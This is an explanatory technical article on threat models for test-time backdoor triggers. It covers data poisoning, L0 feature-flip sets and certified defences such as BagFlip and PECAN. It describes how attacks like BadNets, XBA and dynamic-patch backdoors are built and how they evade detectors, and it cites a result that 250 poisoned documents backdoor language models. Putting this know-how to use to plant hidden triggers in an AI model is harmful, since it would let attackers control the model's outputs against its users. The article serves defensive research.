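# Threat models for test-time backdoor triggers in neural networks

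## How a backdoor attack works in training and at test time

A backdoor attack on a neural network has two stages. During training, the attacker tampers with the data or the procedure so that the network learns a hidden rule. Once the network is in use, the attacker activates this rule with a trigger, a particular change to an input, and the network gives the answer the attacker wanted. Inputs without the trigger get normal answers, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first such attack on image classifiers. Researchers have since built backdoors into malware detectors, sentiment classifiers and large language models.

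Defending against these attacks starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change. For the test-time stage, the defender has to decide which triggers to consider, such as small stickers or a tint over the whole picture, and this choice determines what they can hope to prove.

A classifier takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "dog". The input is a row of numbers, called features. A feature might be the brightness of one pixel in a grey photograph, or the number of sections in a computer program's file. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels on a large set of examples.

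### One red square, from training to use

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and picked 1% of the training images at random (500 of 50,000). They added a small red square to each of these images and changed its label to class 0. They describe this change as a trigger function, which takes an image and its label and returns the same image with the square added and the label "class 0". The attacker also has a budget, which is the largest fraction of the training set that the attacker may change in this way.

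Training then goes ahead as usual. The 500 altered images show different things and have only the label and the square in common, so a network that doesn't use the square gets most of them wrong. Training pushes the weights towards using the square because this corrects those errors with almost no loss of accuracy on the untouched images, hardly any of which contain such a square. Gu and colleagues saw this in a network that read handwritten digits, where some filters in the first layer had become dedicated to recognising the trigger.

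At test time the attacker needs only the part of the trigger function that alters images. If they paste the square onto a new photograph, such as one of a horse, the network outputs class 0, even though it classifies the photograph correctly without the square.

A successful attack must also keep performance on clean inputs about where it would have been without the tampering. Attackers meet this condition easily. In one digit experiment by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without tampering, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. Checking accuracy on held-out clean examples, the usual quality test for a classifier, would not have revealed the backdoor.

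Someone looking through the training set might still notice a horse with the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker therefore leaves the labels alone and typically alters examples that already have the desired label. This typically takes more poisoned examples, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, regards it as more realistic in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but they don't control the labels, which antivirus software or some other outside process assigns.

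The number of poisoned examples can be small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text mixed with documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The count may well differ for other tasks, such as image classification, but the result makes it hard to dismiss an attacker who can only slip material into public data.

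### Evasion, poisoning without a trigger, and the gap between them

Two other families of attack each use one half of this procedure. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the test input, searching for a change that flips the answer. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs in a network that nobody sabotaged. A backdoor attacker does not need to search, because they choose the trigger in advance and can pick something inconspicuous. In trigger-less poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for instance to make the network mislabel one chosen image. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

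The difference matters most for certificates, which are proofs that a prediction stays the same under every change in a stated set. Here, D is the clean training set, x is a clean test input, and A(D, x) is the label that a network trained on D gives to x. D′ and x′ are any tampered versions of D and x that the stated set allows.

| Attack | Training data | Test input | What a certificate must prove |
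|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | clean | changed | A(D, x′) = A(D, x) |
| Trigger-less poisoning | changed | clean | A(D′, x) = A(D, x) |
| Backdoor | changed | changed | A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) |

A proof of the bottom line also proves the two above it, since an attacker may leave either the training data or the test input unchanged. Proving either of those does not prove the bottom one. An evasion certificate compares one network's predictions on two inputs. If that network was trained on poisoned data, the certificate shows that the trigger does not change its prediction, but not that a clean network would have made the same prediction. A trigger-less certificate compares two networks' predictions on one input. If that input already contains the trigger, the certificate shows that a clean network would have given it the same label, but that label may still be wrong.

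Certified defences usually report a certified radius for each test input, which is the largest number of training-set changes under which the prediction provably stays the same. When a defence has no proof for an input, it can abstain by declining to predict. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a defence classifies correctly with a radius large enough for a given amount of poisoning. The definition includes correctness because a defence can also certify that a wrong prediction will stay the same.

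The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the trigger turns from correctly to wrongly classified. Abstentions don't count as successes for the attacker, so a low rate can make a defence look much better than it is. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) tested feature partition aggregation against large image patches and reported an attack success rate of 0% with an abstention rate of 100%. Radii in *PECAN* are also not directly comparable with those in *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022), because *PECAN* counts replacing one training example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, while *BagFlip* counts it as one.

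Most of the certified results come from a few datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 784 features, one per pixel. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 features because every pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, so recolouring one pixel can change three features. CIFAR10-02 contains only the CIFAR-10 images with labels 0 and 2, which gives 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. EMBER is a malware-detection dataset of 600,000 training and 200,000 test programs, each with 2,351 features.

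Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two undemanding image datasets. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder image benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the one-sided defences on EMBER, a malware dataset. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, then altered three features of each malicious program at test time to try to make the network classify it as harmless. Without any defence, the attack success rate was 67.16%. Deep partition aggregation, which splits the training set among many networks and takes a vote, certifies only against poisoned training data and reduced the rate to 33.91%. CROWN-IBP, which certifies only against changed inputs, reduced it to 6.64% but abstained on 64.49% of the malware. PECAN, which combines the two kinds of proof, reduced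 it to 2.19% and abstained on 68.35%.

The 33.91% are cases in which deep partition aggregation had a valid certificate for the full amount of poisoning that the experimenters used. If the certificates are sound, the same ensemble trained on clean data would also have classified the altered malware as harmless. Part of the trigger's effect is therefore ordinary evasion, because the three altered features make malware look harmless even to a model trained on clean data. A defence that examines only the training data cannot prevent that part.

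The other comparisons are less clear-cut. CROWN-IBP's 6.64% has a standard error of 2.25 points, and PECAN's figure comes from a single run, so the gap between them is suggestive at best. On MNIST, deep partition aggregation matched PECAN at 0.46% because PECAN's best setting made the two methods identical. On CIFAR10-02, PatchGuard++, an evasion defence for image patches, kept the attack success rate to 1.64%, but it abstained on 98.07% of the triggered images and classified 0.30% of them correctly. The logical gap in the table is a better reason to distrust one-sided defences than any of these figures.

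### Who runs the training

The discussion so far has assumed that the defender controls training. *PECAN* assumes this too, and its attacker can alter the training set and the test input but not the training process. The defender can then split the data, add noise to it or train a thousand networks instead of one, and certificates against poisoning depend on steps like these. Souly and colleagues study an attacker with the same limits, who plants documents on the public web or among the examples that outside contractors supply.

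Gu and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker. Their victim sends a network design and a training set to an outside firm, or downloads a finished network, and accepts the result if it scores well enough on held-out examples. The attacker is the firm, which may add training examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write the weights by hand. Further training by the victim does not reliably remove the backdoor's effect. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs on clean Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

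Recent papers still distinguish attackers who only poison the data from those who control training or the weights. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoned data as the common route, and control of training or direct edits to a pretrained model as the more complex threat. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) separates the two because poisoning affects the model only indirectly and can leave traces in its internal representations, whereas an attacker who sets the weights has fine-grained access to them. An attack's name does not always show which kind of attacker is involved. Gu and colleagues planted their BadNets backdoors mainly by poisoning the data, but in some digit experiments they also had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge. Later authors, including Zhang and colleagues, use BadNets as a pure data-poisoning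 attack.

Which proofs apply depends on who runs the training. Each line of the table is a statement about A, a training procedure that the defender knows and runs. If the attacker runs the training instead, a bound on the number of poisoned examples gives no guarantee, because the returned weights may not come from any training set. Certificates with a radius measured in training examples therefore hold only against the data-only attacker. Against a malicious trainer, the defender can only work on the finished network, either by proving that its answers withstand certain input changes or by searching it for a trigger. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed operate on the finished network, and about a third intervene during training.

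### Why the allowed changes have to be written down

A useful certificate has to assume limits on how the attacker can change both the test input and the training data. If a trigger could change the input in any way, x′ could be a real photograph of a dog, and the certificate would have to prove that the network gives the dog the same label as the horse. Only a network that gives every input the same label could satisfy this. Similarly, an attacker who can replace all the training data can teach the network whatever they like.

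Researchers can instead skip the proof and test a defence against known attacks, but this approach has a poor record. NIST reports that one group circumvented 13 published defences against evasion and another bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, both using stronger attacks than the original evaluations had. For backdoors, Abad and colleagues retested selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, and found that they performed well below the published claims. Good results against five known triggers are therefore evidence only about those triggers and perhaps similar ones.

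A sensible attacker will pick a trigger outside the stated set that a defence covers, and no proof can prevent this. But Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence rests on some assumption about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers state it. A trigger can be something that natural images already contain, such as a hat, and then nothing in the data marks it as an attack. Stating the assumption lets anyone check whether it covers a given trigger.

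Even a modest set of allowed attacks is far too large to check one by one. For a training set of 1,000 examples of which the attacker may modify ten, Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible tampered versions above 10^30, so a certificate has to come from an argument that covers all of them at once. Such arguments need the set of allowed attacks to have a simple shape. For the test input, a common choice is to limit how many features the attacker may change, but not which ones or what values they take.

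## The set of inputs that differ in at most s features

The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ. It ignores the size of each difference, so turning a black pixel slightly grey counts the same as turning it white. For an input x and a whole number s, the feature-flip set F_s(x) contains every input within L0 distance s of x:

F_s(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ s }

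Here ‖x − x′‖₀ is the L0 distance. An attacker limited to F_s may pick any s features, set each to any value in its range, and pick different features for the next input. On black-and-white images, F_1(x) consists of x and every image that differs from it in exactly one pixel.

### Changing features, labels or both

In *BagFlip*, Zhang and colleagues apply F_s to training examples as well, and define two related sets that involve the label y. The label-flip set L lets the attacker change the label and nothing else. The combined set FL_s allows up to s changes in total, with a changed label counting as one of them:

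FL_s(x, y) = { (x′, y′) : ‖x − x′‖₀ + [y ≠ y′] ≤ s }

The square bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Test inputs come without labels, so at test time FL_s reduces to F_s, and under L the attacker cannot change anything. L therefore only makes sense for trigger-less poisoning.

| Set | Allowed change to a training example | Allowed change to a test input |
|---|---|---|
| F_s | up to s features | up to s features |
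| L | the label | none |
| FL_s | up to s changes, counting the label as one | up to s features |

In FL_s, a label change counts as one of the s changes the attacker can make to each training example. Under FL_1, the attacker can therefore flip one pixel of a training image or change its label, but not both. The red-square attack on CIFAR-10 changes both the pixels and the label of nearly every image it poisons. FL_{s+1} is needed to cover a trigger of s features planted with wrong labels, since F_s allows only feature changes and so covers only clean-label attacks. Zhang and colleagues used FL_1 to compare BagFlip with an earlier defence called FeatFlip, so those certificates do not cover even a one-pixel trigger planted with wrong labels.

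### The condition on the training set and the test input together

Write S_r(D) for the training sets that an attacker can make from the clean set D with r changes. A prediction is robust to a backdoor attack if

for every D′ in S_r(D) and every x′ in F_s(x): A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

The right-hand side is the label the clean model gives to the clean input. The two "for every" clauses together let the attacker coordinate the stages, for instance by training the network to react to the pixels they will later flip. The defender fixes s first, then tries to certify the largest possible radius r.

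BagFlip and PECAN both use F_s for the test input but define S_r(D) differently. In BagFlip, the attacker modifies up to r training examples, and F_s limits the changes to each one, as it does for the test input. If the attacker's options differ between training and test time, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the union of the two sets for both. For an attacker who can change three features in training and ten at test time, that union is F_10. The resulting certificate is still valid, but it is harder to obtain than one based on the attacker's actual limits.

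In PECAN, the attacker can make up to r insertions or deletions, and an inserted example can have any content and label. Modifying an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so with 2r changes PECAN's attacker can produce every training set that BagFlip's attacker can produce with r modifications, whatever the value of s, and many others. For the same s, a PECAN certificate with radius 2r therefore covers more attacks than a BagFlip certificate with radius r.

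On MNIST with F_1, BagFlip still certifies some predictions when the attacker modifies between 0.98% and 1.63% of the training set, while PECAN certifies none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the methods' different definitions of the allowed changes.

PECAN can leave the content of poisoned examples unlimited because r caps their number, and the clean examples can outweigh them. In a trigger-less test of BagFlip by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker could rewrite 0.40% of the MNIST training images at will, and one setting still had a certified accuracy of 74.19%. The test input needs a strict limit because there is only one, so nothing can outweigh an unlimited change to it.

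### When the defender has only the poisoned data

The robustness condition starts from a clean training set D and a clean input x, which a real defender may never see. The defender has a training set D′ that someone may have poisoned and an input x′ that may contain a trigger. Zhang and colleagues prove that PECAN's certificates are still meaningful in this case, because both of its perturbation sets are symmetric. If an attacker turns D into D′ with r insertions and deletions, reversing each of them turns D′ back into D with r changes. Similarly, if x′ differs from x in s features, then x differs from x′ in the same s features.

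The defender can therefore run PECAN directly on D′ and x′. A certificate with radius r covers every pair of a training set within r changes of D′ and an input that differs from x′ in at most s features. The unknown clean pair is one of these, so PECAN would have given the same label with the clean data and input.

If the attacker could only insert examples and the defender used the same insertion-only set, the argument would fail, because getting from D′ back to D requires deletions, which that set does not contain. Even with symmetric sets, the defender has to assume that the attacker stayed within r and s, since the certificate can't confirm it.

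### A small patch against sixteen pixels anywhere

The size of F_s is easiest to see on black-and-white MNIST, where each of the 784 pixels is either on or off. BagFlip also uses MNIST in this form. Suppose the attacker can place a 4×4 trigger patch anywhere on the 28×28 image.

The patch's top-left corner can go in 25 × 25 = 625 places, and its 16 pixels can form 2^16 = 65,536 patterns. That makes 625 × 65,536 = 40,960,000 triggers. They produce somewhat fewer different images, because a patch changes nothing where it matches the pixels underneath. For a given digit, a computer could run a small network on all of these images.

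Each of these patches changes at most 16 pixels, so F_16(x) contains all the resulting images. It also contains every other image that differs from x in up to 16 pixels, however scattered. A black-and-white pixel has only one other value, so the number of images in F_16(x) is the number of ways to choose up to 16 pixels out of 784:

C(784, 0) + C(784, 1) + … + C(784, 16) ≈ 8.5 × 10^32

F_16 is thus roughly 2 × 10^25 times as large as the list of patches. Greater colour depth widens the gap. If each feature has K other values, each choice of k features to change gives K^k different inputs instead of one, so the general count is the sum of C(d, k) · K^k for k from 0 to s, where d is the number of features.

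A certificate for F_16 therefore protects against every 4×4 patch, in any position and with any pattern, even if the defender doesn't know that the attacker uses patches. But it is much harder to get than a certificate for patches alone. A strip of pixels two high and eight wide might close the top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. A 4×4 patch is too narrow to cover that strip, but F_16 contains the altered image. A network that correctly reads the image as a 9 would fail the F_16 condition, even if no patch could fool it. The lack of a certificate for F_16 is therefore only weak evidence that a patch attack would work.

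The patch experiments in *PECAN* show the difficulty in practice. Zhang and colleagues used 4×4 patches on MNIST and 8×8 patches on CIFAR10-02, and omitted BagFlip because its certified accuracy against patches of these sizes is zero. For their own method, they replaced the evasion certifier they had used for F_s with the patch defence PatchGuard++.

BagFlip's certificate for black-and-white images also covers attackers who use shades of grey, provided the defender rounds every pixel to black or white before training and prediction. Rounding treats each pixel separately, so an attacker who changes s grey pixels changes at most s rounded ones. Rounding also discards detail, which can reduce accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept four levels per feature.

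### Pixels or colour channels

On colour images, the meaning of s depends on what counts as a feature. An 8×8 patch covers 64 pixels with three colour channels each, so the patched image lies in F_64 if features are pixels but may require F_192 if they are channels.

Some papers count each color channel of a pixel as a feature, and others count the whole pixel as one. Zhang and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 image as having 3,072 features, which is the number of channel values. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts a pixel as changed if any of its three channels changes. *Sparse-RS* (2020) covers both kinds of attack and describes them as two threat models that are not directly comparable.

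The same s means different things under the two conventions, but certificates can be converted between them. A certificate for s pixels also covers any s channels, because changing s channels affects at most s pixels. Covering any s pixels requires a certificate for 3s channels, because each pixel has three channels. A certificate for 64 channels therefore guarantees protection against only 21 fully recoloured pixels, about a third of the 8×8 patch.

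The choice of unit also arises for text. A language classifier usually turns each word into a list of numbers, and replacing one word can change every number in its list. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, treat the word as the unit, so s limits the number of replaced words. This works if the classifier encodes each word independently of its neighbours.

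### How F_s relates to other distances

Many certificates limit the size of a change instead of the number of changed features. Size is often measured by L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. An L2 ball of radius R around x contains every input within L2 distance R of x. If all features lie between 0 and 1, changing s of them gives an L2 distance of at most √s. The L2 ball of radius √s around x therefore contains F_s, so a certificate for the ball is also a certificate for F_s.

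The reverse is false, even for s = 1. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28×28 greyscale image is shifted by 1/28 of the full range, the L2 distance is √(784 × 1/784) = 1, so the new image lies in the ball of radius 1. But it differs from the original in all 784 features, so it is not in F_1.

In *BagFlip*, Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that differ in at most one feature as the same as the set within an L2 distance of 1, reasoning that feature values lie between 0 and 1. This would be right if every feature could only be 0 or 1, because each change would then have size 1. But the sets differ with the four levels the paper uses for CIFAR-10. If the levels are evenly spaced, changing nine features by one level each also gives an L2 distance of 1.

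The mistake matters because they use it to compare BagFlip with RAB, an earlier certified defence. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, work with L2 distance on continuous features, so their certificates also have to cover faint changes spread over a whole image. Their limit also applies to the poisoned training set as a whole:

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²) < R

Here δ_i is the pattern added to the i-th poisoned example, and ‖δ_i‖ is its L2 size. Suppose an attacker flips one pixel from black to white in 1.5% of the 12,665 training images of the digits 0 and 1. That is about 190 images, so R must exceed √190, or roughly 13.8. BagFlip's limit on each example stays at one pixel however many examples the attacker poisons. In another respect, however, RAB's guarantee is weaker, because it compares the poisoned and clean models on the same triggered input. The two sets of certified accuracies therefore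 measure different guarantees, which makes BagFlip's lead over RAB hard to interpret.

The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range, whereas F_s allows large changes to a few pixels. When black-and-white images are treated as greyscale, neither set contains the other unless the radius reaches 1 or s reaches the number of pixels. Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN with L∞ balls, of radius 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and found certified accuracy similar to that for F_1, though neither result implies the other.

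Proof tools designed for L∞ balls can still help, because they can usually handle a different limit for each feature. If s chosen pixels can take any value and all the others stay fixed, the resulting images form a box, and F_s is the union of these boxes over all choices of s pixels. However, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, count 1.6 × 10^10 boxes for MNIST at s = 4 and 3.2 × 10^14 at s = 6, and consider checking them one by one infeasible for any s above 2.

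Replacing all these boxes with one box that contains them doesn't work either. Any pixel might be among the chosen s, so every pixel in the larger box must be able to take any value. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that this box is the entire input space, over which no useful network is robust.

Many fast proof methods need a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. F_s is not convex. For example, if two images each have a different pixel changed from black to white, the image halfway between them has both pixels grey, so it differs from the original in two features instead of one. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the convex hull of F_s, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a grey-scale image whose pixels are all fully black or white, the hull contains every image whose pixel changes add up to at most s. For other images, the same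 limit applies after each change is divided by the largest change possible in that direction.

By the volume formula, the hull of F_16 on MNIST takes up less than 10^−986 of the input space. But it contains images that an attacker limited to 16 pixels can't produce, such as one with all 784 pixels shifted by 2%. A proof that holds over the whole hull has to cover these images too.

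## Fixed patches, moving patches and chosen features: triggers inside the set

Many published backdoor attacks use triggers that change only a few features, so the triggered inputs lie in F_s for a fairly small s. F_s covers these triggers whether they look the same on every input or vary from one input to another.

### Pixels and stickers

Gu and colleagues used two triggers on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. The one-pixel trigger lies in F_1, the smallest set that allows any change. In one version of the attack, the network had to label triggered images of one digit as another. They tried this with the single pixel for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, and in every case at least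 99.91% of the triggered images got the attacker's label.

Gu and colleagues used three triggers for their traffic-sign classifier, a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with these triggers as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

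A physical sticker has no fixed s, because the number of pixels it covers depends on its distance from the camera. A sticker that covers 10×10 pixels in one picture covers 20×20 when the sign appears twice as wide and tall, so the required s rises from 100 to 400. A certificate for F_100 would apply to the distant sign but not the near one.

Weber and colleagues tested RAB on three triggers, each scaled to an L2 size of 0.1: a single altered pixel at the centre, a group of four altered pixels, and a fixed noise pattern over the whole picture. On greyscale images, the first lies in F_1 and the second in F_4, while the noise pattern may need an s close to the total number of pixels. At this L2 size, the one-pixel trigger changes its pixel by only a tenth of the full range, whereas an attacker limited to F_1 can turn a black pixel white. Resisting the faint pixel is therefore weak evidence that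 a defence would resist the bright one that Gu and colleagues used.

### A few chosen features of a program

XBA, an attack on malware classifiers, sets a few influential features to chosen values. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) selects these features with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature pushes a classifier towards "malicious" or "benign" on a given program. Adding up these estimates over many programs shows which features matter most. The attacker writes the chosen values into benign programs, which enter the training set with their correct labels, and later writes the same values into malware.

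They choose the features and values in two ways. The independent strategy picks the most influential features first and then a value for each, for instance a common value that is only weakly tied to either class. The combined strategy builds the trigger step by step:

1. Pick the feature that pushes most strongly towards "benign".
2. Pick a value of that feature that is common and also points towards "benign".
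3. Discard every program in the data that lacks this value, and repeat with the rest.

Because of the third step, real benign programs already contain the finished combination. Severi and colleagues found hundreds or thousands of such programs even for triggers of up to 32 features. With the independent strategy, three or four features were typically enough to produce a combination that no real program had.

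They tested the attack on EMBER, first against LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, using eight-feature triggers and poisoning 1% of the training set. With the best independent strategy, the model detected less than 3% of the triggered malware, all of which a clean model had detected. The attack was less effective against a neural network, and trigger size mattered more. At the same poisoning rate, the most effective strategy reduced the network's accuracy on triggered malware to 5.05% with 32 features and 0.75% with 128.

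An eight-feature XBA trigger lies in F_8, which also allows any other eight features and any values in their ranges. Most of these changes would be very hard to make in a working program. Most EMBER features are hashed, which scrambles many properties of the file into a few numbers that an attacker cannot easily control. Severi and colleagues discarded these features, leaving 35, then removed those that depended on one another in conflicting ways, leaving 17. There are 24,310 ways to choose eight features from 17, and about 2.3 × 10^22 ways to choose eight from all 2,351 in EMBER. A certificate for F_8 has to cover every choice from the full 2,351, including a great many changes that nobody knows how to make.

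The restriction to 17 features weakened the attack. In the runs that Severi and colleagues used to test defences, LightGBM still detected 55.8% of the triggered malware at 1% poisoning. They report that doubling the poisoning to 2% restored the attack to about the strength it had with a free choice of features. Only 61–66% of the real malware files they successfully altered still worked as malware.

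But real edits can change more features than the attacker selected. Adding a writeable section to a Windows program changes at least two features, the number of writeable sections and the total number of sections. Severi and colleagues left the total out of their triggers for this reason, but it still changes in the file. A defender who sets s to the number of features in the trigger may therefore set it too low. Experiments that edit the feature values directly, without building a program, do not have this problem.

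### Patches that vary from input to input

A static trigger is the same pattern in the same place every time. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, let both the pattern and the place vary. They define the triggered input as

A(x, t, κ) = t·κ + x·(1 − κ)

Here A is a function that adds a trigger, unlike the training procedure A(D, x) in the robustness condition. The mask κ is 1 for each feature that the trigger covers and 0 for every other feature. The multiplication is feature by feature, so the result takes the values of the covered features from the trigger t and the rest from x. For a static trigger, t and κ are the same for every input.

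Salem and colleagues give three ways to produce dynamic triggers. In Random Backdoor, the attacker makes a new patch of random values for each poisoned image and puts it in a place chosen at random from a list, which had four places in their experiments. The network learns to react to random patches in those places. To trigger several labels, the attacker needs separate places for each label, because the patterns are random and only the position can indicate the label.

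The second method, the Backdoor Generating Network or BaN, replaces the random draw with a small neural network that turns random numbers into a patch. The attacker trains this generator together with the classifier, pasting each batch of generated patches onto clean images and using the classifier's errors on them to update both networks. The generator learns to make patches that the classifier can easily recognise. Nothing in the training objective rewarded variety, so on MNIST the patches came out nearly identical until Salem and colleagues added more randomness to the generator.

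The conditional version, c-BaN, also gives the generator the attacker's target label. The pattern can then identify the label, so patches for different labels can appear in the same locations.

Salem and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight classes according to whether the person was smiling, wore make-up and had an open mouth. With all three methods, the backdoored models gave nearly 100% of triggered images the intended label, even when every label in the dataset had a backdoor. With a backdoor for every label, accuracy on clean images was as follows:

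| Dataset | Clean model | Random Backdoor | BaN | c-BaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 92% | 92.1% | 92% |
| CelebA | 70% | about 2% better than clean | about 2% better than clean | similar to clean |

On MNIST, c-BaN needed a patch of 5×5 pixels to reach 100% success without losing clean accuracy. Those triggered images lie in F_25, and they stay there if the attacker makes the patch partly transparent, because F_s does not limit the size of each change. The attack still worked perfectly when the patch and the underlying image each contributed half of each final pixel value.

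### Why F_s does not distinguish static from dynamic triggers

A(x, t, κ) equals x wherever κ is 0, so the triggered input differs from x in at most as many features as κ has ones. If κ has at most s ones, the triggered input lies in F_s(x), whatever the pattern and wherever the patch sits. The patch can also vary between inputs, because F_s(x) describes the possible changes to one input. An attacker can put one patch in the corner of one digit and a different patch in the middle of the next, and each triggered digit only has to lie in the set around its own original.

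In *PECAN*, Zhang and colleagues accordingly list both patches that differ between inputs and XBA's predetermined features as attacks that F_s covers.

Assuming that the trigger is static makes the proof for a single prediction easier only if the defender already knows something about the trigger's pattern or position. If they know only that the attacker always uses the same patch of a given size, they still have to check every pattern in every position on that input, which gives the same set of images that a moving patch could produce.

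Assuming a static trigger could help with a guarantee about several inputs together. Suppose that only a patch in the top left corner fools a network on one digit, and only a patch in the bottom right corner fools it on another. An attacker with a static patch can fool the network on either digit but not both, yet neither digit gets a certificate, because some allowed patch works on each. Certified accuracy can therefore understate how well a defence would do against a static trigger.

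The training changes covered by BagFlip and PECAN don't need a consistent trigger either. Each poisoned example may carry a different patch, because Zhang and colleagues define BagFlip's limit separately for each example, and PECAN doesn't limit the content of poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that feature partition aggregation, another certified defence, can't handle patches that move.

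### What the network learns during training

F_s does not distinguish static from dynamic triggers, but they differ in what the network has to learn. With a static trigger, the network can learn to recognise one pattern in one place, and the resulting backdoor can be brittle. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images, then moved or recoloured the square at test time. Moving it by two or three pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the success rate sharply, but brightening them had no effect.

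This suggested defending the network by altering every image before classifying it, which takes little computation. Li and colleagues mirrored the images left to right, or shrank them by a few pixels and placed them at a random position on a black background of the original size. In one of their networks, mirroring reduced the success rate of the static square from 100% to 1.1%, and shrinking by four pixels reduced it to 1.6%. Shrinking also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 87.6%. Mirroring failed against another attack, whose trigger was symmetrical.

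Attackers can prepare for these alterations during training. Li and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images before training on them, so that the network saw the trigger in many positions. The square then succeeded 100% of the time under every alteration they tried. They also photographed printed images from different distances, and this network still gave the attacker's label, while a network backdoored without the random changes did not. They show only a few photographs, but the result fits with the Post-it experiment by Gu and colleagues, who had scaled the sticker to the size of the sign in each poisoned training image.

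An attacker who knows that the defender mirrors every image may not need to retrain the network. They can paste a mirrored trigger in the bottom left corner, and the defender's mirroring puts it back in the position the network was trained on. The original and mirrored triggers each change at most nine pixels, so a certificate for F_9 that accounts for the mirroring would cover both. A low success rate for the original square shows only that one image in the set no longer works.

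Networks can learn triggers that move among a limited number of places. Salem and colleagues got the same results with eight and 16 places for the c-BaN patch as with four, but when they allowed every place in the image, both clean accuracy and attack success dropped significantly. On MNIST, c-BaN also needed triggers in 30% of the training data to reach 100% success. F_s allows a patch anywhere, so it gives the attacker more freedom than this attack could use.

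If the trigger is static, a defender who catches one triggered input can cut out the patch, paste it onto correctly labelled images and retrain the network to ignore it. Many detectors search for a single small change that works on many inputs. Salem and colleagues report that two of these detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, flagged none of their dynamic backdoors.

### Who can plant a dynamic trigger

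F_s covers the triggers that BaN and c-BaN produce, but a certificate against poisoned data does not necessarily cover the attacks themselves. In their standard form, both methods train the generator and the classifier together, so the attacker must control training. These certificates apply only when the attacker does not control training.

Random Backdoor needs only poisoned data. Salem and colleagues also found a way to use the other two methods without controlling training. They trained the generators on CIFAR-10 with their own classifier, converted the colour patches to grey, and used them to poison MNIST. The victim's network then classified 100% of triggered images as the intended label.

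Certificates against data poisoning apply to this version in principle, but the attack poisoned about 10% of the training data, far more than current certificates can handle. On MNIST, BagFlip can't certify any predictions once 1.63% of the training data is poisoned, even if the attacker changes only one pixel per image.

Attacks called "dynamic" also differ in what the attacker needs. *PECAN* (Zhang et al.) uses the word for BadNets-style attacks that place different patches on different inputs, which require only poisoned data. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses it for triggers that a generator computes from each image, and its attacker has full control of training.

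The attacker wants each trigger to work only on the image it was made for. During training, the attacker gives 10% of images their own trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Another 10% get a trigger made for a different image but keep their correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. The attacker also penalizes the trigger generator for making similar triggers for dissimilar images, because otherwise it produces the same pattern for every image.

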